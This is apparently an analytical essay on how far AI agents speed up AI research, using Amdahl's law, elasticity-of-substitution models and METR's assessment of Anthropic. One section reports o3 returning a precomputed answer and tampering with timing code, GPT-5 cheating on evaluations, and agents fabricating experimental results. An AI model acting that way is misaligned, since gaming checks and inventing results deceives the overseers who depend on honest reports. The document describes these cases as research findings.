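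Overconfidence about a general explanation is harder to correct. Suppose a change to the training data improves a small model, and the agent concludes that the cause is better grammar in the new text. Fewer repeated documents could have produced the same score. Training agents to avoid this error requires an experiment that separates the two explanations, and for an unfamiliar problem nobody has designed one yet. A person with broad scientific experience might still notice that the conclusion goes further than the evidence. If models can't do this outside the problems they were trained on, they also lack generality.

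### Cheating on the metric

In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its RE-Bench attempts. In one case the task was to make a program faster. o3 instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and tampered with the code that measured the time. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such behaviour, it answered no. On another group of METR's tasks, where models usually could not see the whole scoring program, o3 cheated in less than 1 percent of attempts.

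The problem extended beyond o3. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated monitoring detected many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR now searches agents' attempts for signs of cheating, has several people check the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores before it calculates a time horizon.

Neither a lack of general intelligence nor a lack of feedback explains o3's behaviour. The model could say what the user wanted, and it understood the scoring program well enough to defeat it. Reinforcement learning does provide feedback, but it rewards whatever gets a high score, so a model that succeeds by cheating in training will learn to cheat more often. More training of the same kind could make the problem worse, and a more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

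Better scoring should help, and developers can also train a model to report loopholes instead of using them. But in open-ended research the agent often has to write the scoring program itself, so it has many chances to choose one that is easy to score well on. An automated laboratory that accepted false gains might build them into its next model, so a person or another system would have to catch them. People do much of that checking today.

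### Losing track of the task

*Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, written by a researcher who worked on Google's PaLM 2, tests models by asking them to reproduce a short workshop paper. The original program, about 500 lines long, randomly changes three-dimensional shapes and keeps those that look most like a given word, such as "elephant", according to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The models could follow a one-line request and debug their own code for some time. But they sometimes pursued a wrong explanation for an error much too far, or got past a failure by inventing an assumption. They also had trouble judging by eye whether a shape looked right.

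An agent that invents an assumption may spend hours building on it. The fabricated results in MLR-Bench could arise in a similar way, when an experiment won't run and the agent makes up results to finish its paper. Training that rewards finished work encourages such inventions unless the grading can detect them.

Agents can also lose track by misunderstanding the assignment. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no earlier public model had, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. In ResearchGym, the agent also managed its time badly, gave up on slow experiments too soon, and ran out of room in its context window.

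Agents have probably improved the most on this failure. They can now finish tasks that take humans 27 hours, so they must have become much better at keeping track of their work, and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed how much a better memory can help. Developers can train this skill on any long task whose final product a computer can check. The write-up of the reproduction test predicted that models would overcome all of their weaknesses on it within a year, except possibly their difficulty coming up with simple, original ideas.

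### Telling good ideas from bad ones

On a separate open-ended research task, METR found that Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent that makes this mistake can do the rest of the work carefully, honestly and persistently and still produce nothing useful. For example, an agent studying whether a model gives safe medical advice might count how often the model recommends seeing a doctor. Even if the agent runs that experiment perfectly, the best score would go to a model that recommends a doctor for everything, including paper cuts.

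METR's evaluation-design task tests the same ability, as does Sunlight (METR, 2026), an open-ended research and report-writing task that METR used before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. People still have to judge the results, which makes feedback scarce. A model trained to please human graders might also learn to write proposals that only sound useful.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that nothing can replace the slow feedback on research taste. On this view, even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter, so training with AI judges, human preferences or simulated research will not be enough.

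AI agents' improvement over the past year on METR's evaluation-design task is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, because no program can score that work. Some of what the agents learned from checkable tasks may have carried over to it. Developers may also have trained them on evaluation design directly, since laboratories do it routinely, and in that case the improvement is weaker evidence of general ability.

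### Whether more feedback would be enough

The usual explanation for this uneven performance is that developers train models heavily on tasks that can be checked automatically. This explanation fits the timing of recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability began to rise faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

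The explanation is hard to confirm from existing test results. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for properties of METR's tasks that would predict which ones agents find hard, and found little support for any of its hypotheses. It attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data. METR designed nearly all of those tasks to have clear goals and automatic scores, so they can show little about how agents perform when both are absent.

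A better test would train a model to avoid one of these failures in one field and then check whether it avoids the same failure in others. For example, a developer could reward a model for carefully repeating experiments on language models and then give it a robotics problem. If it repeated its experiments there too, the earlier failure was probably due to missing feedback. If the developer had to train the habit again for every new field, the model would lack people's usual ability to carry such habits between fields, since a scientist who learns to distrust small samples in one subject tends to distrust them in the next.

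Critics can argue that a lack of feedback holds AI agents back partly because the agents lack general intelligence. People develop research judgment from a few dozen projects, even though the results are late and ambiguous, while a model may need thousands of scored attempts. On this view, the ability to learn from so little is a large part of a person's general intelligence.

That may be a fair description of the difference, but as with unwritten know-how, a frontier lab doesn't need its models to learn the way people do. It can generate far more feedback on small experiments than any person could use. But feedback is scarce for decisions about the largest experiments, which a lab can seldom afford to repeat.

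## How much the tasks only people can do limit the speed-up

A frontier lab that doesn't trust its models with its largest experiments can leave those decisions to people and automate the rest. The speed-up then depends on how much of the work people still do. Aschenbrenner allowed that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if people still do that tenth at their current speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

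### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Count the time the project took before AI as 1. Let *p* be the share of that time spent on tasks that AI now speeds up, and let *s* be how many times faster those tasks go. They now take *p/s*, while the other tasks still take 1 − *p*. The overall speed-up, *S*, is the old time divided by the new time:

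*S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI can now do 90 days' worth of the work 20 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 4.5 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 14.5 days and is 6.9 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never be more than 10 times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *p* of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

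| Share of the old work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

A faster AI would help a great deal if AI could do 99 percent of the work, but it would barely help at 50 percent, because the project would already be close to the maximum speed-up that the remaining human tasks allow.

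In the 100-day example, people's tasks grow from 10 percent of the project's time to 69 percent. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

If 5 percent of AI research needs near-general intelligence, a system without it can't make the research more than 20 times as fast. That ceiling makes the critics' point precise, but Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade of progress in a year needs only a tenfold speed-up. A small share of work that only people can do therefore doesn't rule out that scenario by itself.

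### What happens when researchers change how they work

The formula assumes that a project keeps the same tasks in the same proportions, and that people and AI take turns. Researchers who use AI a lot soon stop working that way.

People and AI agents can work at the same time. While agents run one experiment, a researcher can think about the next. If the two parts of the 100-day project overlapped completely, it would take only as long as the longer part, which is 10 days. The project would reach its maximum speed-up even if AI were only 20 times as fast as people.

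AI also creates new tasks. If people need five days to check what the agents did, the project takes 19.5 days and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 5.1. Other new tasks are ones nobody would have bothered to do by hand, so counting the time AI saves on them overstates how much the research has sped up. A researcher who asks for 20 charts can truthfully say that last week's work would have taken far longer without AI, even if they would have drawn only two of those charts by hand.

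Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of labour uplift. An uplift of 4 means AI is as valuable to the company as having staff who, without AI, could do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Having four times as many staff would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work. The claim that "AI does 90 percent of the work" is weaker still, and can be true when the uplift is far below 10.

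Automation also changes the proportions of human and machine work. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort may run ten quick experiments instead of spending a day working out which one is worth running. This replaces some slow human work with fast machine work, which Amdahl's law does not account for.

### When one kind of work can replace another

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. The usual formula for research output, *Y*, assumes that *σ* is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

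*Y = [β·x^ρ + (1 − β)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here *x* is the amount of work of the kind that AI speeds up, *y* is the amount of every other kind, and *β* is the share of time that *x* took before AI. If AI makes the first kind *s* times as fast, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the overall speed-up is:

*S = [β·s^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))*

When *σ* is 0, this becomes Amdahl's law, with *β* in place of *p*. When *σ* is 1, the formula divides by zero, but as *σ* approaches 1 the result approaches *s^β*. Economists call this case Cobb-Douglas. The next table uses the earlier project, in which AI does 90 percent of the old work 20 times as fast.

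| Elasticity, *σ* | Overall speed-up | Ceiling if AI did its part instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 14.8 | None |
| 2 | 18.1 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, and the slower kind eventually limits the overall pace. Above 1, they are substitutes, and the research could continue even if people stopped contributing. At exactly 1, there is no ceiling on the speed-up, but some human work is always necessary.

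The right value probably depends on the size of the experiment. When experiments are small, trying ten ideas can replace much of the judgment about which is best, but this doesn't work for a three-month training run because nobody can try ten versions of it.

The share of research tasks that only people can do can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, with *σ* between 0 and 1, and assumes that each 1 percent improvement in AI technology cuts this share by *μ* percent. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the share from 10 to 5 percent doubles the ceiling on the speed-up. Much of the dispute about AI-completeness can be restated as a dispute about *μ*. If the remaining tasks need near-general intelligence, *μ* will be close to zero and the ceiling will hardly move until AI is nearly general.

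### Tasks whose qualities multiply

When AI takes over a task, quality changes as well as speed. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the separate tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin the product. Economists named this kind of model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a machine does a task at a given quality, and the worker spends the time saved on the remaining tasks.

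Suppose a researcher has 12 hours to choose an experiment, code it and analyse the result. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the project's quality is the product of the three. With four hours on each task, the project's quality is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If AI does the coding at the same quality, the researcher can spend six hours on each of the other two tasks, and the project's quality rises to 4 × 6 × 6 = 144. Even if AI codes only half as well, the project's quality is 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, which is still higher than without AI.

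Amdahl's law misses this gain because it counts only the time people save. In AI research the gain could be valuable, since choosing experiments better saves computing time. But the example assumes that judgment keeps improving in proportion to the time spent on it, and a sixth hour of thinking about an experiment probably improves judgment less than the first. Because the quality of each task multiplies that of the others, an error in one can also undo good work in the rest. One wrong random seed wasted SmolLM3's first trillion tokens of training, despite careful planning and analysis.

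Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the average exposure of a job's tasks to automation is a poor guide to what will happen to the job. The outcome depends on which tasks are bottlenecks and how workers redistribute their time around them. Averaging Epoch AI's ratings from 0 to 5 has the same problem. A laboratory where every task is at level 4 could be in a very different position from one with the same average but an essential task at level 0.

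Their model also implies that automating part of a job can raise the worker's income, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research and pay people with good research taste more than it did before.

### Computing power as a second bottleneck

Researchers can spend less time coding and more time thinking, but that doesn't give them more chips. Even a laboratory without any human bottleneck would have to wait for its experiments to run. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main limit on how much abundant AI labour could speed up progress. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

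How tight this limit is depends on a second elasticity of substitution, between labour and experiment compute. More labour can make up for scarce chips if it goes into designing better experiments, or into learning more from small ones. Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the elasticity is 1:

*speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45*

With the same chips, ten times the labour would then make software progress 3.5 times as fast, and more labour would always help a little. A slightly lower elasticity would limit how much extra labour could ever speed up progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's comparison with American manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7. If that figure held for AI research, and both inputs were equally important to begin with,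 even unlimited labour would make progress only about five times as fast. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if companies can easily replace labour with computing, they should have bought much more computing per employee. *σ* is estimated as the percentage rise in computing per employee for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that computing and labour are strong substitutes.

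But frontier models also grew over the period, so an experiment near full size needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, which measures computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, extra labour adds nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

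The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu estimated spending on research computing from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, so the ceiling applies again.

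In their model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a runaway improvement in software alone unless each advance makes the next one easier to find. They consider that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion. Their model also counts experiments without accounting for how well they are chosen. If AI became steadily better at predicting full-scale results from small runs, the same chips could run a growing number of useful experiments. A rising taste multiplier would have a similar effect, so better judgment might ease the compute bottleneck as well as the human one.

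Other inputs can also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists training data, the chips for the final training run, and the chips that run the automated researchers. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has fewer left for experiments when it runs more automated researchers.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) cautioned in July that translating code output into research productivity is difficult. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to do so that month in a note giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

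Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not sped up anything else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the labour uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83. For other elasticities the calculation takes one more step, because Anthropic reported how much code people produced and not how fast they wrote it. If coding gets faster and people also spend more hours on it, output rises for both reasons. Writing *M* for the rise in code output and *U* for the labour uplift, and keeping *s* for the speed-up in coding, Kwa derives:

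*M = s^σ / U^(σ−1)*

With *M* fixed at 8, each elasticity implies a different speed-up in coding and a different division of the working day, but almost the same uplift.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the elasticity matters least when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the constant *e*), which is close to 8. The uplift is more sensitive to what share of their time researchers used to spend coding. If they spent 30 percent instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 1.9, and if they spent 70 percent, it would be 4.3.

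An elasticity of 0 does not fit the data. Under Amdahl's law, a researcher who needs equal amounts of coding and other work can at most double the output of both, however fast coding becomes. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can replace some other research work or that much of the new code contributes little to research. Kwa leans towards the first explanation because the model assumes researchers spend their time where it helps research most.

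The second explanation has some support. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa calculates that the middle estimate, 1.83, would reduce the uplift to about 2, after also allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also write code they barely need, such as a tool that draws a project's dependencies, and some write more because coding with AI is fun. They can also misjudge the benefit. Open-source developers in the trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

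Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suspects that these effects together leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which would make the Cobb-Douglas uplift only 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. The Cobb-Douglas figure of 2.83 could also be too low, because it leaves out any help with reading, writing and planning. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the figure would rise to 3.22.

An experiment can avoid the problem of changing tasks by giving everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two AI models, so the speed-up over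 working without AI could be much larger. But the task is easy to check, and people choosing what to study might gain less.

### From doubled progress to labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, and works out how much labour uplift would explain the doubling.

1. **From overall progress to software progress.** A model's capability depends on its software and on the computation used to train it. AI has sped up only the software part, so that part must have more than doubled its pace. If software used to supply two-thirds of progress, it must now be advancing 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2. If it supplied half, the figure is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
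2. **From software progress to labour.** Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. In a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives both equal weight, and with no unusual growth in experiment compute, progress rises with the square root of labour. The labour uplift is therefore between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.
3. **From starting the acceleration to sustaining it.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each further one takes more work. After several months at the new pace, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may have grown to about 10.

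Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra's figure would mean that every researcher does ten days of work in one day.

Under Amdahl's law, an overall speed-up of 10 requires 1 − *p* to be at most 1/10. So if the labour uplift is tenfold, people still do at most a tenth of the old work at their old speed, measured by the time it used to take. If AI does its part only 20 times as fast, the human share is about 5 percent.

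This inference combines two uncertain models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not be surprised by progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and estimate the part due to AI at 1.7 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI itself would account for less than half of the acceleration.

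The table below shows how much these assumptions matter. It covers only the first two of Cotra's steps and assumes that software previously supplied two-thirds of progress. The right-hand column applies Amdahl's law to each result.

| Assumption | Labour uplift | Most of the old work that can still depend on people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubled; labour and experiments count equally | 6.3 | 16% |
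| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 21 | 5% |
| Elasticity of 0.7 between labour and experiments | 12 | 9% |
| Experiment compute grew in step with labour | 2.5 | 40% |
| AI made progress 1.7 times as fast | 4.2 | 24% |
| AI made progress 1.3 times as fast | 2.1 | 48% |
| AI made progress 3 times as fast | 16 | 6% |

Redwood Research considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible. Its preferred weight of 0.55 gives an uplift of 5.3. The inferred uplift is higher if compute is a tighter bottleneck, because labour must then have increased more to produce the same progress with the same chips.

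The right-hand column also depends on the assumption in Amdahl's law that the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If people and AI can partly replace each other's work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold uplift would be possible with people still doing up to 32 percent of the old work. At an elasticity of 1 or more, a large uplift sets no firm limit on the human share.

These limits all depend on how long tasks take, which is a poor measure of how much ability they require. A decision that only people can make, and that takes one hour of a researcher's 160-hour month, would cap the speed-up at 160 times, far above any estimate here. Yet it might be the hardest part of the job for AI to learn. A tenfold uplift would therefore be compatible with the critics' claim that full automation needs near-general intelligence, as long as the work needing such intelligence had taken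 up little of a researcher's time.

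## What has happened inside laboratories with people still choosing the goals

Cotra inferred the tenfold uplift from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled. That estimate is the best public evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research before it can do all of that research. If it can, models well short of general intelligence could start the process that the one-threshold argument describes, even if they couldn't finish it.

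### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

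METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR considered the figure highly uncertain.

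### The index behind the estimate

The main published evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index to compare models that had taken different tests. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which in its simplest form predicts a score like this:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores at once, and each model's *C* is its value on the index.

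If *α* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and models one, two and three points more capable should score 73, 88 and 95 percent. Going from 88 to 95 percent therefore reflects the same gain in capability as going from 50 to 73. When models are close to full marks, a few badly worded questions can shift their estimated capability a good deal. METR lists the growing saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks among the reasons its estimate could be wrong.

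AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The public and internal data overlap very little, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Most of the tasks have clear answers because grading for an index like this must be cheap and consistent across many models. Known answers and automatic tests allow that, while grading research proposals would require a panel of experts for every model. In the write-up of a survey discussed below, METR warns that benchmarks may cover only a narrow range of the relevant work, partly because developers prefer tasks that are cheap to grade.

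This limits what the doubling means. AECI measures the models that the research produced, and that research included the usual messy decisions about what to try, so the estimate does concern the pace of real research at a frontier lab. But it measures that pace by gains on checkable tasks, and the models' research taste may have improved much more slowly over the same year.

### From 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace

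In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

Those assumptions matter because a point on the index has no natural size. Analysts have to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and an assumption that stretches the hard end of the scale makes recent progress look faster, because recent models have been gaining there. Brinsa reports that different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.

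When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, in which case part of the increase would be a return to normal.

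Anthropic's public models alone don't show whether its pace changed or it made a single jump. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, its best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview landed 5.8 points above that trend line, about five months early, but the later and less capable Opus 4.7 fell back almost exactly onto it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump, and notes that the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

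Some acceleration looks likely, since even the lowest of these estimates is above 1. But a factor of 1.1 would be hard to notice, while a doubling is enough to change forecasts. METR settled on the higher figure partly because of evidence it was not allowed to publish.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its previous level. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

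Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

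Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, and Epoch AI linked them to an earlier acceleration. The average pace over that period may therefore be lower than the pace just before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. That claim covers only the computation used to train the models, so it doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic probably bought more chips for experiments as its researchers became more productive. The company could afford more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue is growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and points out that more revenue means more money for computing power.

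Both explanations could be true, because AI that writes experiments faster makes each additional chip more useful. Dividing the credit between AI and chips would then be partly arbitrary, but it still matters for the one-threshold argument. Step 3 of that argument relies on the chips a developer already has, so progress that came from buying more chips supports that step less.

### What Anthropic redacted

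Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions affect two conclusions most. According to Cotra, the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. It also includes the analysis behind METR's finding that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) singles out this finding as significant. The economic models lacked the data to settle whether chips or human decisions will soon limit the speed-up. METR has seen better data, but other researchers can't use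 it to choose between those models.

The full evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

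Earlier, in August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported at the time. Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was a speedup just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2.

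Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at 2 times the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

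### What the staff say about their own speed

Anthropic also reports that by August 2026, AI was leading 26 percent of the company's research work and at least collaborating in more than 90 percent. Leading and collaborating correspond roughly to levels 4 and 3 on the scale described earlier. So in about two-thirds of the work, AI did large parts of the job while a person made the decisions.

In May, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the most open-ended programming sessions, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The rate can change when employees give Claude different work, and a session can count as successful even if nobody needed the result.

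In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the average estimate had reached about 12 times for Anthropic's most capable internal model, which was newer than Mythos Preview, in informal polls where employees voted with emoji on the company's Slack. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

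In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought the company had overlooked in its argument the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. Six months later, METR concluded in its own assessment that something like this had probably happened.

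METR's own survey, from February to April 2026, separated two kinds of productivity gain, speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work a person delivers). An example from Anthropic shows the difference. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Measured by speed, AI saved four years. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise, so they were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

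The 349 respondents were software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. In one question, they estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have had to hire to replace them. The median value gain was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and the median speed gain was 3.

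The largest claims came from seven people, who each gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that AI had slowed down the open-source developers who thought it was speeding them up.

These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic. METR found its respondents largely through GitHub, academic directories and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents could use. But the survey suggests that anyone using a figure for speed to estimate value should first reduce it by a third or more.

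### Ryan Greenblatt's lower estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's article on the fourfold figure, doubted it for a different reason, which was that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity. Greenblatt guessed that the true figure in April was about 1.55 under the article's strict definition of labour uplift, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

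Greenblatt's formula for software progress can be used to compare these figures with METR's estimate. The calculation below assumes, as Greenblatt does, that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, and that the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before.

| Labour uplift | Source of the figure | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess, April | 1.2 times |
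| 4 | Anthropic's poll, March | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 | What a doubling of progress requires | 2 times |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls, October | 2.9 times |

The poll results from October imply a pace near the top of METR's range. If the pace has only doubled, the staff are overestimating their uplift by a factor of more than two, unless a shortage of chips slows progress more than Greenblatt assumes.

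Greenblatt's April guess doesn't fit October either. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected progress this year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, well below METR's central estimate. The guess may have been right in April, because Anthropic has introduced several stronger models since then.

Events have favoured Greenblatt on another point, the uplift needed to double Anthropic's overall progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that this would take about ten times the uplift it was then observing, or roughly 40x, while Greenblatt thought about 5x would be enough. Progress has apparently doubled since then, and even the staff's generous estimate of their uplift is only 12x.

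### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

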